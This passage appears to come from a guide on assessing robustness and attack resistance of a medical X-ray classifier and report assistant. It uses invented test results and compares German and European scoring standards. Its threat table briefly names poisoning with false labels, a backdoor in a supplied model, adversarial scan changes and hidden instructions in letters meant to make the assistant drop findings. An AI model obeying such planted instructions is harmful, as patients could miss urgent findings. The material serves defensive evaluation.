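Suppose the company rejected version 4.3 and retrained the classifier with adversarial training. An independent team then tested the new version, 4.4, on fresh scans. All results are invented, and the intervals are 95% Wilson intervals.

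| Threat | Measures | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False labels from one hospital | Cap on each hospital's share; second reading of labels (see data quality) | The worst of 12 retrained models finds 1,760 of 2,000 urgent scans: 88% (86.5–89.4%) | At least 86% |
| Backdoor in the supplied image model | Inventory; replacement model; hashes (see IT security) | In one drill, staff proved the version and switched to the replacement in five hours | One day |
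| Altered scan | Adversarial training; signed scans (see IT security) | Attack hides 9 of 180 scans: 5% (2.7–9.2%) | At most 10% |
| Hidden instruction in a letter | Separate reading of each document; check that the draft lists every finding | 0 of 400 instructions remove a finding (0–0.95%) | At most 1% |
| Finding out who was in the training data | No exact scores in the interface for other software | 1,040 of 2,000 guesses are right: 52% (49.8–54.2%) | At most 55% |

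Version 4.4 passes because each interval lies wholly within its limit and the drill took less than a day. The rest of the entry records what the table can't show:

- **Scope:** classifier version 4.4 and the current report assistant, with the hashes of all files and settings.
- **Precondition:** a valid audit of conventional IT security.
- **Attacker:** a team with a full copy of the classifier, 15 working days, and changes of at most two grey levels per pixel.
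- **Untested threats:** larger changes, objects placed in front of the detector, side-channel attacks, and false labels from two hospitals at once. Nobody has shown that the supplied model or its replacement is free of backdoors.
- **Residual risk:** someone who altered 20 urgent scans could hide about two of them, and those patients might wait up to four hours.
- **Accepted by:** the company's head of patient safety, on 1 October 2026.
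- **Expiry:** 1 October 2027, or earlier if the company changes the system, someone publishes a better attack, or insurers start to pay according to the classifier's answers.

The untested threats need their own line because a missing result can raise a score. If the company in the first example had skipped the attack test and the assessor had averaged the other three scores, the classifier would have scored 92.3 instead of 74.25. An assessor should leave out a criterion only if it doesn't apply to the system, and should otherwise treat a missing test as a gate the system hasn't passed.

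The expiry date matters more for resistance to attacks than for resistance to noise, because a new attack can make a test outdated even if the model, the scanners and the patients stay the same. One year is only a convention, and a shorter period makes sense for the assistant, since attacks on language models change quickly.

The evidence file behind the entry should contain everything needed to repeat the tests, including the test scans and the random seeds. Altrabsheh and colleagues want a company to be able to reproduce its quality results exactly. They consider exact reproduction more important than speed, and would allow it to take as long as the original run, plus several days for setup.

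### Counting each control once

A single control can easily appear three times in a quality assessment. For example, the data team lists the digital signature on the hospitals' exports of training images as proof of origin, the security staff list it as protection against tampering, and the model team lists it as a defence against poisoning.

Suppose all three criteria would score 60 without the signature, and each team adds 15 points for it. The average rises from 60 to 75 and passes a threshold of 70. If only one team counts it, the average is 65 and the system fails. A reader could take the higher average as evidence of three independent improvements, but a single stolen key would undo all of them.

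Some schemes make this mistake easy. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), a German specification for describing AI products, allows the same indicator to count under several criteria. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) separates the evidence more clearly. According to its *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, a customer usually needs one audit report on traditional IT security and another on AI-specific risks, and must read both to get a complete picture.

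The X-ray company can keep a register that assigns every control one number, one owner and one category. The signature belongs under IT security, because the hospitals would need it even if a program with hand-written rules read the scans. The second reading of labels belongs under data quality, because it also catches honest mistakes. The attack-resistance entry refers to both controls, but they earn no points there.

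Giving credit for test results instead of controls also helps. In the poisoning test, the testers falsified labels before the hospital signed the export, so the signature could not have improved the result. As a final check, the assessor can cross one control off the register and see which claims no longer hold. If several claims fail, the file should say that they depend on the same control.

### How existing schemes combine results

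#### ISO/IEC TS 25058

ISO/IEC TS 25058 gives guidance on evaluating systems against the international quality model. According to its introduction, it contains no exact measurements or thresholds, because these depend on the system. It has a clause for each quality characteristic but none on combining the characteristics into a rating.

ISO/IEC recommend finding a system's breaking points and then deciding whether it is robust enough for future needs. This advice is useful for attack tests. If the X-ray company knows that the attack success rate first exceeds 10% at three grey levels, it knows how little margin it has above the two levels in its threat model. ISO/IEC plan to revise the document that contains this recommendation.

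#### The German standards

Hauschke and Hildebrandt provide a scoring rule in VDE SPEC 90012, a specification published by VDE, the German association for electrical engineering. An assessor grades each indicator from A to G, converts the grades to scores from 0 to 6, and takes a rounded average for each criterion. The assessor then takes a rounded average across the criteria to get a grade for a "value" such as reliability.

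Reliability has two criteria, robustness by design and robustness in operation. The first has eight indicators, and one of them asks about protection against attacks. Consider a company with no such protection and top marks for everything else, and assume that the attack indicator has no special status:

1. Robustness by design gets one G and seven As. The average is 6/8, or 0.75, which rounds to 1, a B.
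2. Robustness in operation gets an A, or 0.
3. The average of 1 and 0 is 0.5, which rounds up to 1. The product gets a B for reliability.

The specification has a gate that can prevent the first of these results. If an indicator is a "negative anchor", a G on it makes the whole criterion a G. But it has no such gates one level higher, so a G and an A still average to a D.

The attack indicator also measures documentation. A company gets an A if it has defined its measures, including those it took during training, and documented them with the product, even if every attack succeeds. A product with several parts gets the lowest grade among them, which is a better rule for attacks. Hauschke and Hildebrandt set no minimum grade but allow companies, users and public authorities to set their own.

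The newer German standard, MISSION KI, came out in November 2025 and draws partly on this specification. It sets minimum grades, according to *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. A company first rates how much protection each requirement needs, as high, moderate or low. It then grades its system from A to D, and a high need requires an A. The system passes only if every criterion reaches its minimum, so a strong result on noise can't make up for a weak one on attacks.

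Setting the target before looking at the measures follows an older German method, the test catalogue of the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS (2021), which was another source for MISSION KI. The catalogue puts the analysis of protection needs and the targets before the criteria and measures.

The MISSION KI standard treats robustness and cybersecurity separately. VDE's *AI and Quality* (2026) places robustness to disturbances under reliability, and resistance to attack under AI-specific cybersecurity. The standard does not quantify residual risk, and a pass means only that the documented measures appear appropriate. It covers systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, so the X-ray company could use the method but would need other evidence for Article 15. A result applies to one version and lapses after a major modification, a change of purpose or a material change in outside conditions.

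Companies assess themselves under MISSION KI, and outside validation is optional. VDE helped develop the standard and offers consulting on applying it, according to its *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026). This consulting can improve a company's documentation, but it doesn't replace an independent attack test.

#### EN 18286

EN 18286 sets out how a provider should manage quality under the AI Act. In the October 2025 draft, CEN and CENELEC adapted an international definition of quality and removed the words "degree of", so quality means fulfilling the regulatory requirements. A system that meets only six of the seven essential requirements therefore lacks quality in this sense, and a provider cannot average across the seven. But accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together form one of the seven, so a careless provider could still average across those three.

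The provider sets its own measurable quality objectives and chooses the standards or technical solutions it will use to meet each requirement. The X-ray company's 10% limit would be one of these objectives. An auditor could check whether the company set the limit, tested against it and acted on the result, but EN 18286 does not contain the number.

CEN and CENELEC approved the final version in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The final wording may differ from the draft.

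| Scheme | How it combines results | Who sets the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 25058 | No rule | The organisation that evaluates the system |
| VDE SPEC 90012 | Rounded averages, with gates for some indicators | Companies, users or authorities, if they want a minimum |
| MISSION KI | A minimum grade for every criterion | The standard links grades to protection needs, which the company rates |
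| EN 18286 | The system must meet every regulatory requirement | The provider, through its quality objectives |
| Drug manufacturing framework | Thresholds for each quality dimension; managers decide on release | The company, according to risk and before the test |

A company that has to set its own threshold could calculate one. Deutsche Telekom derives a "required robustness" score from the effects and probability of wrong decisions, and compares it with the "actual robustness" of the process, the model and the data. This method suits equipment faults better than attacks, because the probability of an attack would be a guess.

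### Should there be a single rating?

A hospital manager choosing among five products will not read five evidence files, but can use a single rating to reject unsuitable products quickly and set a minimum in the contract. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) makes a similar case for MISSION KI, arguing that uniform criteria let public buyers compare products and help small companies prove their quality in tenders. A rating with a pass mark also gives a company's engineers a strong argument for funding to fix a weakness.

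The case against a single rating is that results from different threat models can't be compared. Imagine two suppliers of X-ray classifiers:

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Sees only "urgent" or "not urgent" | Has a full copy of the model |
| Largest change per pixel | One grey level | Two grey levels |
| Attack | Standard toolkit | Designed for this product |
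| Attack success rate | 5% | 15% |

A rating based on the last row puts supplier A ahead. If B's testers had a full copy of A's classifier to work with, their attacks might make it miss 60% of urgent scans. A single rating therefore favours the supplier that assumes the weakest attacker, and a supplier that tests honestly loses the contract.

Buyers can reduce this problem by prescribing the threat model. A group of hospitals could require every bidder to submit its classifier to the same laboratory, which would test each one with the same attacker knowledge, limit on changes and number of days. Altrabsheh and colleagues similarly recommend that a company use one risk assessment method for all its AI systems. The comparison of bidders would still be imperfect, because a good attack has to fit the particular defence, and the laboratory may devise a better attack for one product than for another.

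An overall pass or fail is reasonable if the assessor derives it from gates and states its conditions. For the X-ray classifier, the line on altered scans could read: "Pass. Version 4.4, attacker with a full copy of the classifier, changes of up to two grey levels, valid until 1 October 2027." A manager can read that in a few seconds and ask the other four bidders for the same details.
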